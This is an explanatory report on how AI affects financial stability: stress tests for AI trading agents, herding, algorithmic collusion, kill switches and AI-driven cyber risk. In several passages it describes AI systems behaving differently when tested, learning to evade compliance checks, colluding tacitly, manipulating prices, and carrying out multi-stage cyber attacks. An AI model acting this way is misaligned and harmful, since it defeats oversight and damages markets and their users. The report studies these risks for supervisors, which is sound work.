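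**Firms run their own AI systems through the scenario.** A bank could feed falling prices and bad news to a copy of its trading agent and record what it does. Hall mentioned a more aggressive version, the adversarial test, in which a firm uses AI to search for conditions where a model might fail. He drew the lesson from 2008. Securities built from American mortgages looked safe on the assumption that borrowers in different parts of the country would not get into trouble together, and some institutions did not realise how much they could lose if it was wrong. An AI model may also depend on something that seems unimportant in normal times. In the example of the ten funds, however, every agent could pass such a test, because selling £200 million might be sensible for each fund, and the danger would appear only when somebody added up the orders.

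**AI companies lose value.** Hall told MPs that they had spent a lot of time on long-term hypothetical risks, while "the imminent potential risk is from valuations". To test for this, the Bank would cut the prices of AI companies' shares and debt and count the losses of their investors and lenders. The first SWES would need changes to do this, because share prices in its scenario fell by less than in their worst historical episodes and the Bank concentrated on sterling bond markets. The firms with the largest losses might not use AI at all. A hedge fund with no technology shares could avoid losses, even though its AI trading agent might dump gilts in a different crisis.

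The committee's wording suggests that it wants a test in which AI causes or amplifies the shock. The plans that Breeden described in the Bank's reply also cover the economic effects of AI investment and adoption, so the Bank could truthfully say that it had tested for AI without testing the risk that MPs had in mind. Anyone reading an announcement of an "AI stress test" therefore needs to check which kind it is.

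### When a firm cannot say what its agent would do

The SWES depends on firms reporting how they would react, which is reasonable when people make the decisions. A fund's managers know their risk limits and which assets they would sell first, though in a panic they may not do what they reported. The Bank of England cautions that the results reflect the actions firms reported and are not a forecast.

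A simple trading algorithm adds little difficulty to a stress test. If it sells a tenth of a holding whenever the price drops by 3%, staff can apply that rule to the scenario by hand. Staff can't look up such a rule for an AI agent built on a large general model, because its actions depend on its training, its instructions, and the prices and news it receives. Its managers might honestly write "we would hold" and be wrong. Few firms claim deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy from outside suppliers, so many would be guessing.

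The obvious remedy is for firms to run their agents instead of describing them. The design of the first SWES gives some idea of how much would have to change, though this is an inference and the Bank has not proposed such a plan.

The scenario would need far more detail. Forty variables and a daily narrative are enough for a risk manager, but a trading agent may read news and orders by the second. The designers would have to invent realistic news and orders at that pace, since an agent might behave differently if the data looked artificial. They would also have to run the scenario many times, because the same agent can respond differently to the same events. If it sold heavily in eight runs out of a hundred, a single run would probably not show this.

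The agents would then have to react to one another. Two rounds of questions were enough to show that banks would not lend what other firms expected to borrow, but agents adjust all the time. They would need to trade in a shared simulated market where one agent's sale changes the price for the next. Firms would be reluctant to hand over valuable trading systems, but they could perhaps keep the agents on their own computers and send only the orders to the Bank.

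To test trading agents, the Bank would also have to include non-bank trading firms and reflect the speed at which they trade. Hall expected the newest technology to arrive fastest in quantitative trading and high-frequency market making, where firms continually offer to buy and sell. In the first SWES, the Bank interviewed non-bank trading firms but did not include them as participants, and it deliberately simplified the very fast trading in some markets.

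Human decisions would still matter, because a nervous manager can switch an agent off. That protects the firm from the agent's bad decisions. But if many firms switched off agents that had been buying, the market would lose those buyers just when it needed them.

Results would also go out of date quickly. The first SWES used firms' positions at the end of October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more cash in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. During 2024 they became large borrowers. An AI supplier can replace a model much faster than that, and a test of the old version may be a poor guide to the new one.

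A firm can put a copy of its AI agent through the same simulated crisis a thousand times, which it could not do with a head of trading. Once the simulated market existed, these tests could produce better evidence than any questionnaire.

Such testing is not yet urgent for most firms. Few let agents execute trades, and in October 2025 Hall described firms' exposure to hidden weaknesses in their AI models as "tiny". A questionnaire is enough for a pension scheme whose trustees make the decisions. It is less suitable for a few large trading firms that use agents heavily and whose behaviour could move a market.

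### Separate tests, or AI in the ordinary ones

Authorities have faced a similar choice over cyber risk. According to Altiorem's *Cyber risk stress testing for banks*, they typically either add a cyberattack to an existing financial test and estimate the losses, or run a separate exercise to see whether firms could keep operating. The separate exercises have no single measure of damage, and firms don't pass or fail them.

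There is a good case for putting AI into the ordinary stress tests. If a bond loses a fifth of its value, its owner loses the same amount and needs the same capital to cover it, whether an AI agent or a frightened investor started the selling. An AI failure would probably coincide with other trouble, such as high debt or nervous lenders, which the ordinary tests already include. Adding AI to them would also probably take less staff time than running a separate programme. The Bank plans to bring AI scenarios into the tests it already runs.

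Naming AI as the cause of a stress scenario may change nothing else about the test. If the Bank attributed the fall in bond prices to AI, but firms filled in the same forms in the same way, the Bank would learn nothing new about AI.

The cause of a shock can also change how firms respond, and the Bank built its own cyber test on that assumption. Mackinnon and Benjamin note that a confirmed attack could make firms more likely to disconnect, and that reconnection would then take longer. Similarly, if news spread that a flaw in a widely used AI model had caused market prices to fall, firms might shut down every agent built on it, including those working properly. A test that supplied only the new prices would not capture that reaction.

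Existing exercises can cover both a collapse in AI share prices and an AI-assisted cyber attack, provided that the designers rethink the scenario and choose the right participants. Testing the behaviour of AI trading agents requires a new method, but not necessarily a new shock. The Bank could run an ordinary SWES scenario twice, first with managers answering for their firms and then with the agents making the trades. Any difference in the results would be an estimate of the agents' effect.

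## AI systems that make the same decision at the same time

Firms can make the same decision without contacting each other if their AI systems are similar enough. Sales that a market could absorb over several days may then all happen on the same morning.

### What the systems share

The most obvious reason AI systems at different firms might make the same decision is that they share a model. If twenty asset managers build trading agents on the same general-purpose model, the agents will tend to interpret a news story the same way, even though each manager wrote its own instructions.

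Shared data can lead models built by different companies to make the same decision. Two models trained on the same twenty years of prices will probably pick up similar patterns, and neither will have learned much about events that did not happen in those years.

Similar objectives can also lead AI agents to make the same decision. An agent instructed never to lose more than 5% in a month has to sell as its losses approach 5%, whichever model it runs on. Firms that buy from different AI suppliers may therefore still sell at the same time if their agents have similar limits.

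Firms that herd may be copying one another or reacting separately to the same news. Herding is not always a mistake, since selling an airline's shares after oil prices double may be right for every fund that does it.

Common error means that several firms are wrong about the same thing for the same reason, though not necessarily at the same time. For example, ten banks could misjudge the same kind of mortgage for five years before anyone noticed.

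Tacit collusion means that firms compete less than they otherwise would, although they never agreed to. Suppose two dealers' algorithms each learn that when one offers customers a better price, the other soon does too, and both earn less. If both stop offering better prices, customers pay more every day, even if there is never a crash.

A more accurate model reduces the errors its users share, but it may make herding worse because it will attract more users. It does not by itself reduce collusion, which comes from how the algorithms respond to one another.

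### A hundred funds and one price

An example with invented numbers shows how much similarity between funds can matter. A hundred funds each hold £50 million of a bond, and each sells all of it once the price falls to a trigger level set relative to the starting price. Every £1 billion of sales lowers the price by one percentage point, so each fund's sale lowers it by 0.05 points. An outside shock then lowers the price by 2%.

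Suppose first that the triggers are spread evenly, at 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 20%. The shock causes ten funds to sell, and their sales deepen the fall to 2.5%. Two more funds then sell, which deepens it to 2.6% and causes a thirteenth to sell. The fall stops at 2.65% because the next trigger is at 2.8%.

If every trigger is at 2%, all hundred funds sell and the fall reaches 7%. If every trigger is at 3%, no fund sells and the fall stays at the original 2%.

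| Triggers | Total fall after a 2% shock | After a 2.9% shock | After a 3% shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread from 0.2% to 20% | 2.65% | 3.85% | 3.95% |
| All at 2% | 7% | 7.9% | 8% |
| All at 3% | 2% | 2.9% | 8% |

In the market with spread triggers, each further one-point fall in the price causes five funds to sell a total of £250 million, which lowers the price by another quarter of a point. That fall causes enough selling to lower the price by a further sixteenth of a point, and so on, so the selling dies away after adding about a third to the original shock. The selling would sustain itself only if each one-point fall caused at least 20 funds to sell, lowering the price by at least another point.

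The last row is the most worrying. The market where every fund has its trigger at 3% looks calmer than the mixed market after shocks of 2% and 2.9%, but raising the shock from 2.9% to 3% adds 5.1 points to the fall. Somebody who had seen only small shocks, even over many years, would have good evidence for mistakenly concluding that this market was stable. A stress test with a single 2% shock would also miss the danger, so its designers would have to try several sizes.

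The example leaves out buyers. If other investors bought £2 billion of the bonds as the price fell, the worst price falls would be two points smaller. But buyers may hold back in a crisis, as they did in the corporate bond market in the Bank's first system-wide exercise, and then each sale lowers the price by more. The danger from AI here depends largely on whether it makes firms' triggers more alike or more varied.

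### Why Jonathan Hall expects convergence

Jonathan Hall of the FPC took up that question in *Monsters in the deep*, a speech at the University of Exeter in May 2024 (Hall, 2024). He presented his argument as a thought experiment about "deep trading agents", neural networks that choose and carry out trading strategies. A neural network turns inputs into outputs through layers of weighted connections, and training sets the weights. Hall stressed that he did not see such agents in the market at the time.

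Hall called his first imaginary agent "Val". It estimates what an asset is worth from economic data and past prices, buys when the market price is too low and sells when it is too high. If Val does this better than people, investors will move their money to firms that use it, and human traders will leave the business. Hall had seen this happen in one part of the market. As a young trader, he raced others to trade on US employment figures within moments of their release, and he says no sensible person now expects to make money that way.

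When everyone trades on the same signal, the profit from it shrinks. That gives firms a reason to look for a different signal, but Hall argues that they may instead borrow more to keep their returns up. Suppose a strategy's return falls from 4% a year to 2% because so many funds follow it. A fund that borrows £1 for every £1 of its investors' money gets back to about 4%, ignoring interest, but a 10% fall in prices now costs its investors 20%. Crowding would then make the funds more vulnerable to losses as well as more alike.

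Hall also thinks human limitations keep markets diverse. No trader can take in all the available information, so traders concentrate on different parts of it and disagree. If one kind of model could take in nearly everything, there would be little reason to put money behind another. He admits this is an intuition. Agents with different training data, settings and time horizons might be as varied as people, and he thinks it quite possible that AI would make markets more diverse at first and less diverse later.

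The argument assumes there is one best way to build a trading agent, which nobody has shown. Shared risk limits are a more immediate problem, because they can cause trouble even if agents don't converge on one design. Hall points to flash crashes, in which automated selling by fast-trading firms triggers more selling, and worries that algorithms with much larger positions could start to behave the same way.

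Errors that AI models share can also lead to herding. Hall illustrates this with a 2014 experiment in which researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for people to notice, and a neural network then classified it, with great confidence, as a gibbon. If many trading agents shared such a flaw, a tiny change in prices might switch all of them from buying to selling. Their managers would have trouble telling whether the model had made a mistake or found something real in the data.

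Hall's second agent, "Flo", predicts what other traders will do and gives little weight to what an asset is worth. If it expects a cheap bond to become cheaper because a pension fund has more to sell, it sells too. Flo could learn that turmoil is profitable and so act to make shocks larger. This would not be visible on a normal day. Hall therefore wants stress tests to check for such hidden tendencies as well as for losses. He also wants testing to continue after an agent goes into use, since its behaviour can change.

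Human traders face the same temptation, and the FCA's market abuse rules exist partly to restrain it. Hall suggested training agents on those rules. He cited Anthropic's 2022 work on training a model to judge its own answers against a written set of principles, called a "constitution". He said somebody would still have to test whether an agent had learned to comply or only to avoid getting caught.

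He described one cautious practice, in which firms use neural networks to search for trading signals and leave the trading to simpler algorithms. This makes each firm's orders easier to predict, but it would not stop firms from herding if their networks all found the same signal.

### Lending, insurance and savings

In lending, shared errors are a bigger worry than simultaneous trades. Suppose that each of ten banks has a one-in-ten chance of using a seriously flawed credit model. If the banks develop their models independently, the chance that at least one model is flawed is about 65%, but the chance that five or more are is only about 1 in 600. If all ten banks use the same model, there is a 10% chance that they all have the flaw and a 90% chance that none do. The average number of banks with a flawed model is one in both cases. As with the funds, uniformity makes trouble less frequent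 but far more severe.

Correcting the error could also do harm. If the supplier of the shared model fixed the flaw, ten banks might start refusing the same kinds of borrower in the same week. A small company that would once have tried another bank would get the same answer from all ten. If a court found that the model discriminated unlawfully, all ten might owe their customers compensation at once.

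The UK appears closer to this in insurance than in lending. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) described the use of AI in managing credit risk as still at an early stage overall, although some lenders used established techniques to screen applicants, score them, set prices and put money aside for losses. Insurers already widely used AI models to set prices and decide which risks to accept.

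Errors shared across firms' models might therefore appear first in insurance, but they should also be easier to correct there. Most motor and home policies last a year, so an insurer that has charged too little can raise its prices at the next renewal, whereas a bank may hold a bad mortgage for decades. Insurance customers could also lose cover. If every insurer's model rates the same streets as likely to flood, the people who live there may be unable to find an insurer, whether or not the models are right.

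Savings are closer to trading, because money can leave a bank in seconds. For example, 200,000 customers might each keep £10,000 in the same bank and have an AI agent look for the best interest rate. If a rival raised its rate, all the agents might move the money that morning. The £2 billion would stay in the banking system, but the first bank would have to pay it out within hours. Without agents, customers would move their money more slowly, and many would never move it.

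In November 2026 the FPC described this kind of risk. It warned that autonomous systems could move deposits and investments faster, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond, even if each system worked as its owner intended (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). It considered the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited, and wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority.

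### Do language models follow the crowd?

The best-known experiment on herding by language models suggests the opposite of Hall's intuition. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, who both worked at the US Federal Reserve, put large language models through a laboratory trading game. As Hansen explained in a conference presentation, they wanted to test whether language models are more rational than people and would make markets steadier, or have absorbed human biases from their training data. They compared the models' decisions with those of financial professionals in an identical experiment from 2009.

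In a simple game of this type, an asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth £0 or £100. Each player in turn receives a private hint that is right, say, 70% of the time, sees what earlier players did, and then decides whether to trade.

If the price always stays at £50 and the first two players buy, a third player with a bad hint should ignore it. The earlier purchases suggest two good hints, one of which cancels the bad one, so the asset is worth £70 on average, more than its price. Every later player should reason the same way and buy, so their own hints never influence anyone.

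If the price responds to trades, it should have risen to about £84 after two purchases. The third player still thinks the asset is worth £70, so she should sell instead of following the crowd. A price that moves quickly enough therefore protects the market from herding.

The language models made fewer such mistakes than the professionals. Hansen and Lee found that the models relied mainly on their private information and less on market trends, and concluded that wider use of AI investment advice could lead to fewer bubbles. Lee presented the results at a conference on AI and systemic risk in June 2026. Hansen and Lee's slides described possible futures ranging from AI with human supervision to fully autonomous systems.

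But the models could also be led to herd when explicitly instructed to maximise profit, following others when that was the best choice. Following can be the best choice when the price adjusts too slowly to reflect the information in earlier trades. A real trading firm would presumably tell its agent to make money, so this variation may be closer to practice than the main result.

A larger difficulty in applying the findings to financial stability is that players in such a game have separate hints, so a player who trusts its own hint adds new information to the market. Funds that run the same model on the same news feed have, in effect, the same hint. Each agent could ignore the crowd and still do what all the others do. The experiment is good evidence about imitation but much weaker evidence about shared inputs, which are the main reason to expect AI systems to act alike.

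In a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, the economist Haoyang Liu said it was uncertain how AI affects herding and how herding affects stability. Either effect could run in an unexpected direction. If a bank really is insolvent, for example, its share price reaches the right level sooner when investors all sell quickly.

### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Other researchers have studied trading algorithms that learn by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning. At the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, the economist Itay Goldstein described two papers he wrote with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes experiments in which the algorithm keeps a table of the profit it forecasts for every action in every situation it might face. After each trade, it adjusts the forecast towards the actual result.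 If it gives new results a weight of 10%, a trade that makes no profit lowers a forecast of £100 to £90. The algorithm usually picks the action with the highest forecast, but it sometimes tries another, and does so less often as training goes on.

The researchers placed several of these algorithms in a simulated market as speculators, who receive information about an asset's value. The other participants were a market maker, long-term investors who pay little attention to news, and "noise traders", whose orders are unrelated to the asset's value. A speculator who trades heavily on good information pushes the price towards the true value and leaves less profit for the other speculators. A cartel of speculators would trade less heavily and earn more in the long run.

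The researchers compared the algorithms' profits with two benchmarks, full competition and a perfect cartel. Profits were well above the competitive level when the market had little noise or a lot of it, but not in between. Hall, describing a 2024 version of this work, said that profits in some environments almost matched those of a full cartel. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) stresses that the algorithms needed no agreement, communication or intent.

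The mechanism differed between the two cases. When there was little noise, an unusual price movement was a fairly reliable sign that somebody had traded too aggressively. The algorithms learned to respond by trading aggressively themselves, which made it unprofitable to be the first to do so.

When there was a lot of noise, the cause was bad learning. Suppose heavy trading would earn £110 on average and gentle trading £100, but a run of bad luck lowers the algorithm's estimate for heavy trading to £95. The algorithm then chooses gentle trading and hardly ever tries heavy trading again, so the estimate is never corrected. When several algorithms make this mistake, the result looks like a cartel. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

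Both made the market less liquid, so a given sale moved the price further, which links collusion to crashes. In the hundred-fund example, suppose that each £1 billion of sales lowers the price by 1.5 points instead of one. After a 2% shock, the total fall rises from 2.65% to about 3.1% if the funds' triggers are spread out, and from 7% to 9.5% if they are all at 2%.

The second paper is more directly about instability. Its algorithms could plan ahead to some extent, and they traded alongside investors who buy whatever has been rising. When good news arrived, the algorithms bought heavily together and pushed the price above the asset's true value. The trend-followers then bought too, and the algorithms sold to them at a profit. Goldstein says this pattern ends in a crash-like reversal. Again, the algorithms could not communicate. Traders who planned such a scheme would risk prosecution for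 market manipulation, but regulators usually look for evidence of communication or intent, and they would find neither here.

Algorithms that set prices for other traders can also respond badly to rules that regulators designed for people. HEC Paris' *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive* discusses the tick size, the smallest amount by which a price can change. US regulators have begun to cut it from a cent to half a cent for some shares, so that dealers can undercut one another by smaller amounts. But a smaller tick gives learning algorithms more prices to try, so they test each one less often, learn more slowly, and can end up leaving a wider gap between their buying and selling prices.

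### From a simulation to a real market

These results are compatible. The Federal Reserve study tested whether language models copy earlier traders, while the reinforcement-learning experiments followed a few algorithms as they adapted to one another over many rounds. Neither focused on what happens when funds hit their loss limits and have to sell. The Bank's Project Logos, which observes language-model agents in a simulated market, may help to fill that gap.

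Simulations are well suited to showing that something is possible. The experiments show that certain algorithms can collude without communicating. Before such work, a regulator could reasonably have assumed that traders had to communicate to collude. Because researchers can change one feature of a simulation at a time, they can also find out why the algorithms collude. This would be hard to do with real trading data, which does not record which firms use which algorithms.

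Goldstein goes further, arguing that the results are quite credible for real markets. He says people may behave differently in a laboratory and at work, but an algorithm behaves the same way in both. That seems right for an algorithm that uses a table of scores, but less convincing for language models. At the same forum, the Bank's Sarah Breeden referred to evidence that some AI models behave differently in testing and in real life.

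Even if an algorithm behaved the same way in a simulation and a real market, the market around it would differ. Real firms can enter or leave, or replace a model halfway through the year, and a compliance officer can ask why an agent has stopped competing. Trial and error also costs money outside a simulation, so firms may not let an algorithm explore for as long as the researchers did. Researchers also cannot use a model market with a few types of trader to estimate how often a crash would happen in the gilt market, or how large it would be. Those estimates would require data on what firms' agents hold, how much they have borrowed and what makes them sell.

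### The Bank's view in 2026

In October 2025 Hall told the Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI use in markets. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Les Commons, 2025) reports that he mentioned potential risks from herding and from closer links between important areas such as gilt trading. If the Bank became concerned, it would normally speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators.

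Breeden was more urgent at Sintra on 30 June 2026. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she agreed that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. Agents that responded similarly to the same triggers could make a crisis more volatile, especially if their objectives drifted from what their owners or the public wanted. She concluded that regulators now have to ask whether the system as a whole can observe and contain what AI models do, as well as whether each firm can use them properly. She also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve every action an agent takes.

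One remedy she wanted simulations to explore was building public policy objectives into the agents, for example by instructing them to sell more slowly when a market is already under strain. A fund whose agent waits while others sell will get a worse price, so few firms would adopt the rule unless their competitors had to as well. But if regulators imposed the same rule on everyone, they would create a new shared trigger. Agents that had to slow down after a 5% fall might all hurry to sell after a 4.9% fall. Hall had argued in 2024 that each firm should fit the regulators' rules to its own model, which would preserve at least some variety.

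Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech at a workshop on quantitative finance. The Bank of England's *Speeches* page gives the title as "Principals and Agents", economists' terms for people who delegate tasks and those who carry them out. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The first two warnings were already in his 2024 speech. The third is about whether anyone will still buy when others need to sell, and it bears directly on another remedy Breeden suggested, stopping the trading.

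### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading for everyone when a price moves too far. For most of the day, US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7%, and again if it falls by 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. A kill switch stops one firm's trading system and usually cancels its outstanding orders. Hall thinks every trading algorithm needs a kill switch and internal limits on losses. Breeden raised the possibility of something similar for a whole market, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

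A pause in trading gives people time to find out whether a price reflects real news and lets buyers return. During the US flash crash of 6 May 2010, the price of the main share-index futures contract recovered after an automatic five-second pause.

The same crash also shows what can go wrong when firms independently stop trading. As prices fell, many automated traders hit their own safety limits and withdrew, each with good reason, because their managers could no longer trust the prices they saw. But some of these firms had been the main buyers and sellers of certain shares, and after they withdrew, a few shares briefly traded for a cent.

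Suppose ten dealers are each willing to buy £100 million of bonds an hour, and investors want to sell £600 million in that hour. The dealers can buy all of it. If five of them switch off their agents, the other five can buy only £500 million, and the price has to fall until someone else steps in. That fall may push the remaining dealers to their own limits. If all ten firms set their kill switches at the same level, they would all stop buying at once, which would cause the same problem as the hundred funds all selling at once.

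Halting the whole market stops everyone from selling, but investors may still need cash. A pension fund that has to meet a margin call by the end of the day and can't sell its shares will sell something else, perhaps gilts. A halt in one market can therefore push the selling into another. It also leaves firms without a current price for what they own, which makes lenders more cautious about accepting those assets as security.

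Traders may also rush to sell before a halt begins. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day at 7%. Prices reached both limits on the first day and again three days later, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Fast AI agents that had learned the limits might make such a rush worse.

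A switch to halt trading would also be hard to operate in UK bond markets, because investors buy and sell most gilts and corporate bonds directly with dealers, so no single exchange could stop all the trading. A switch that stopped only AI agents would be even harder to operate, because the authorities would first have to know which orders came from them. Breeden did not say who would control such a switch or what would trigger it.

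## Cyber attacks and software repairs made faster by AI

AI can threaten the financial system through cyber attacks as well as through trading. Models that write software well are also good at finding mistakes in it, some of which could let an intruder into a bank. In January 2026, the Treasury Committee named AI-assisted cyber attacks as a threat to financial stability. It was mostly anticipating future risks, but within six months there was much more evidence about what the models could do.

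### From one firm to many

Attackers usually get into a computer system through a weakness in its software or setup. The software's maker repairs a weakness in the software by issuing a patch, an update that each user has to install. The patch also gives attackers a clue to where the weakness was, and they can still exploit that weakness against anyone who hasn't installed the update.

AI can speed up both cyber attacks and software repairs and still leave a bank less safe. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank needs 14 days to test and install a patch and attackers need 20 days to work out how to exploit the weakness, so the bank finishes first. If AI cuts the attackers' time to three days, the bank is exposed for 11 days. If the bank also uses AI and halves its own time to seven days, it is still exposed for four days.

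Banks, insurers and clearing houses use many of the same operating systems, databases and free software components, so a weakness in one of these exposes every firm that uses it. A small gang working by hand might attack one firm at a time, which gives the first victim a chance to warn the others, but a gang with many AI agents could try fifty firms in one night.

The damage spreads to the rest of the financial system mainly through payments and settlement. In November 2023, criminals attacked the Chinese bank ICBC's US broker-dealer, which settled trades in US government bonds. The broker-dealer could not settle many trades in the usual way, and for a time it owed about $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank at the centre of that market. ICBC put in money, and the market kept working. If the attack had stopped five such firms, their parents would all have needed cash on the same day, and firms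 waiting for that money might have missed their own payments.

Other firms can find it hard to tell whether a bank has stopped paying because its computers are down or because it is short of money. Lenders who suspect a shortage may hold back their own payments, which leaves another firm short. Firms may also cut their links to a bank under attack, as participants in the Bank of England's 2024 cyber test considered doing, and customers then lose services that the attack had not disrupted.

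### Repairs that cause outages

Software repairs can do damage similar to that of a cyber attack. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted banks, airlines and hospitals around the world.

The FPC expects AI to make this kind of accident more likely, because AI is finding so many weaknesses that need repairs. In the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the committee gave several examples:

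- Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in a single month, about 20 times its normal rate.
- The security company Palo Alto Networks usually reports fewer than five weaknesses a month in its products. In May 2026 it reported 26, and AI models had found most of the problems behind them.
- By 22 May the US company Anthropic had used one model to identify 23,019 possible weaknesses in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. It had told the software's maintainers about 1,596 of them, or 7%.

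The gap in Anthropic's figures suggests that the backlog forms after a model has listed suspected weaknesses, which it can do quickly. Someone then has to rule out false alarms, judge how serious each weakness is, find every system it affects, write a repair and test it. A bank can safely change the systems its customers use only after this work is done. Old technology and large numbers of outside suppliers slow the whole process.

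Suppose a bank installs 100 software repairs a month and one in 200 causes an outage, so it has an outage every two months on average. If the number of repairs rises to 400 a month and hurried testing doubles the error rate, the bank will average four outages a month, eight times as many as before.

The examples probably overstate how much extra work each bank will face. Software makers bundle repairs together, so Mozilla's 423 fixes reached users in fewer than 423 updates. Many of the weaknesses will also be minor, or in software that a given bank doesn't use. But if a bank postpones a large bundle because one repair might break something, it postpones all the other repairs too.

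UK Finance (2026) expected faster patching to cause "change fatigue", limits on testing, and outages. By October, the FCA was warning that AI was exposing weaknesses faster than firms' existing controls could handle (Hodge, 2026, *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*).

### What changed after the January report

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations. Mythos is a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Bailey (2026), the Governor of the Bank of England, later told the Treasury Committee that it was the first model to show this level of ability in cyber security. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon showed a similar advance.

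The AI Security Institute tested both. Two years earlier, the best models could complete only short, self-contained cyber tasks. The new models could carry out, with little human help, multi-stage attacks that would take skilled professionals days. In one exercise, GPT-5.5 worked out how a piece of software functions in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert. Recent models were also the first to complete both of the institute's harder simulations of an attack on a small company's network, though nobody was defending the networks.

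On 15 May the Bank, the FCA and HM Treasury responded with a joint statement, which Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) summarises. In the text on the FCA's website, the authorities judged that frontier AI models' cyber abilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and lower cost. They wanted boards to understand the risk and account for it in spending decisions, including those about software that its makers no longer support. They also wanted firms to repair weaknesses faster, know which outside software they depend on, restrict access to their networks and be ready to restore services quickly.

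The authorities added that they did not intend to introduce new expectations, consistent with their view that the existing rules were adequate. This approach let them respond within weeks, but it also meant that a firm that had neglected its security before Mythos faced sharper warnings afterwards and no new obligation.

Bailey's letter of 9 July, which replied to one Dame Meg Hillier had sent two weeks earlier, suggests how the existing rules could become more demanding. Firms already have to show that they could keep disruption to important services within limits in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Bailey wrote that frontier AI means a scenario must be more severe to count as one. If a simultaneous attack on a bank and two of its suppliers is now plausible, a bank that planned only for an attack on itself has more work to do under the same rule.

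He described firms' preparations only in general terms, because supervisors keep the details confidential. They have good reason to, since a public list of unprepared banks would help attackers. But this meant MPs had to rely on the Bank's account of how well firms were responding, which he said would largely determine the size of the danger to financial stability.

At the end of August he repeated the warning in a letter to the G20 group of large economies, writing as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks across borders. He called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system, according to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. He wanted financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once.

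### The FPC's three scenarios

In its July report, the FPC set out three ways the risk could develop, depending on how much further AI improves, how soon attackers get hold of it and how quickly firms adapt. It gave no probabilities for them.

Much of the difference between them depends on firms' backlog of known but unrepaired weaknesses. If a firm learns of 100 weaknesses a week and repairs 100, its backlog stays the same. If it learns of 150 a week and still repairs 100, it will have 2,600 more unrepaired weaknesses after a year.

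In the best case, AI does not get better at cyber attacks rapidly, attackers do not quickly gain access to it, and defenders adapt in time. Large firms and their main suppliers find and repair weaknesses before attackers can exploit them on a large scale, so the backlog of unrepaired weaknesses stays roughly stable. Constant patching still causes some outages and takes money from other projects. Firms may also come to depend on a few AI companies for their defence. Attacks elsewhere in the economy could leave some businesses unable to repay loans, but the effect on banks would be small.

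In the FPC's alternative scenario, AI improves further but still cannot reliably attack well-defended targets on its own. The largest firms and suppliers adapt, while smaller ones fall behind. The danger comes from what firms share, such as a small software supplier, a common component or a telephone network. An attack on one of these, or a supplier's decision to shut down as a precaution, could interrupt service at many banks, even if every large bank had repaired its own systems.

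In the worst case, AI becomes much better at cyber attacks and the ability spreads quickly, because someone leaks a restricted model or freely available ones catch up. Firms adapt too slowly, and the backlog of repairs grows sharply. Attackers can then use the same weakness at several firms, or firms install emergency repairs without testing them properly. Suppliers cannot help all their customers at once, and disruption spreads through payments, trading and settlement. If nobody can tell how bad the damage is, confidence in the wider system may also fall.

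The FPC expects that firms will need to patch software much faster and more often in all three scenarios. Hurried repairs are therefore likely to cause more outages, even if attackers gain little from AI.

### Have the limits held?

Bailey's letter also gave reasons why the danger in July was smaller than the test results might suggest. The best models were expensive to use at scale, which could deter poorly funded attackers. Only trusted partners had access to the most powerful versions. Success against a simulated network also did not show that a model could reliably break into a well-defended real one, where it would have to work undetected for a long time. He warned against relying on any of these limits to last.

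Access became less restricted in November, when Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it was releasing one underlying model in two versions. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cyber attacks, while organisations working in cyber security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Preventing misuse by most users now depends largely on these safeguards, rather than on restricted access as in July. Bailey had noted that such safeguards are not always reliable.

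Open-weight models are harder to control because their developers publish the files needed to run them. Anyone can alter a downloaded copy, and the developer cannot withdraw it. In July the FPC cited evidence that these models might be only four to eight months behind the best restricted ones. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, about seven months after Anthropic released Mythos. Moonshot had removed material about cyber attacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous version had scored 33%, so the gain was still large, but the test does not show that Kimi can do everything Mythos could.

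Cost is also less of an obstacle than it was. On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security authority, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models.

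The difficulty of attacking a well-defended target has diminished least. The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. This finding excludes undetected attacks, so it is weaker evidence about the most skilled attackers, who are also the most likely to get into a large bank.

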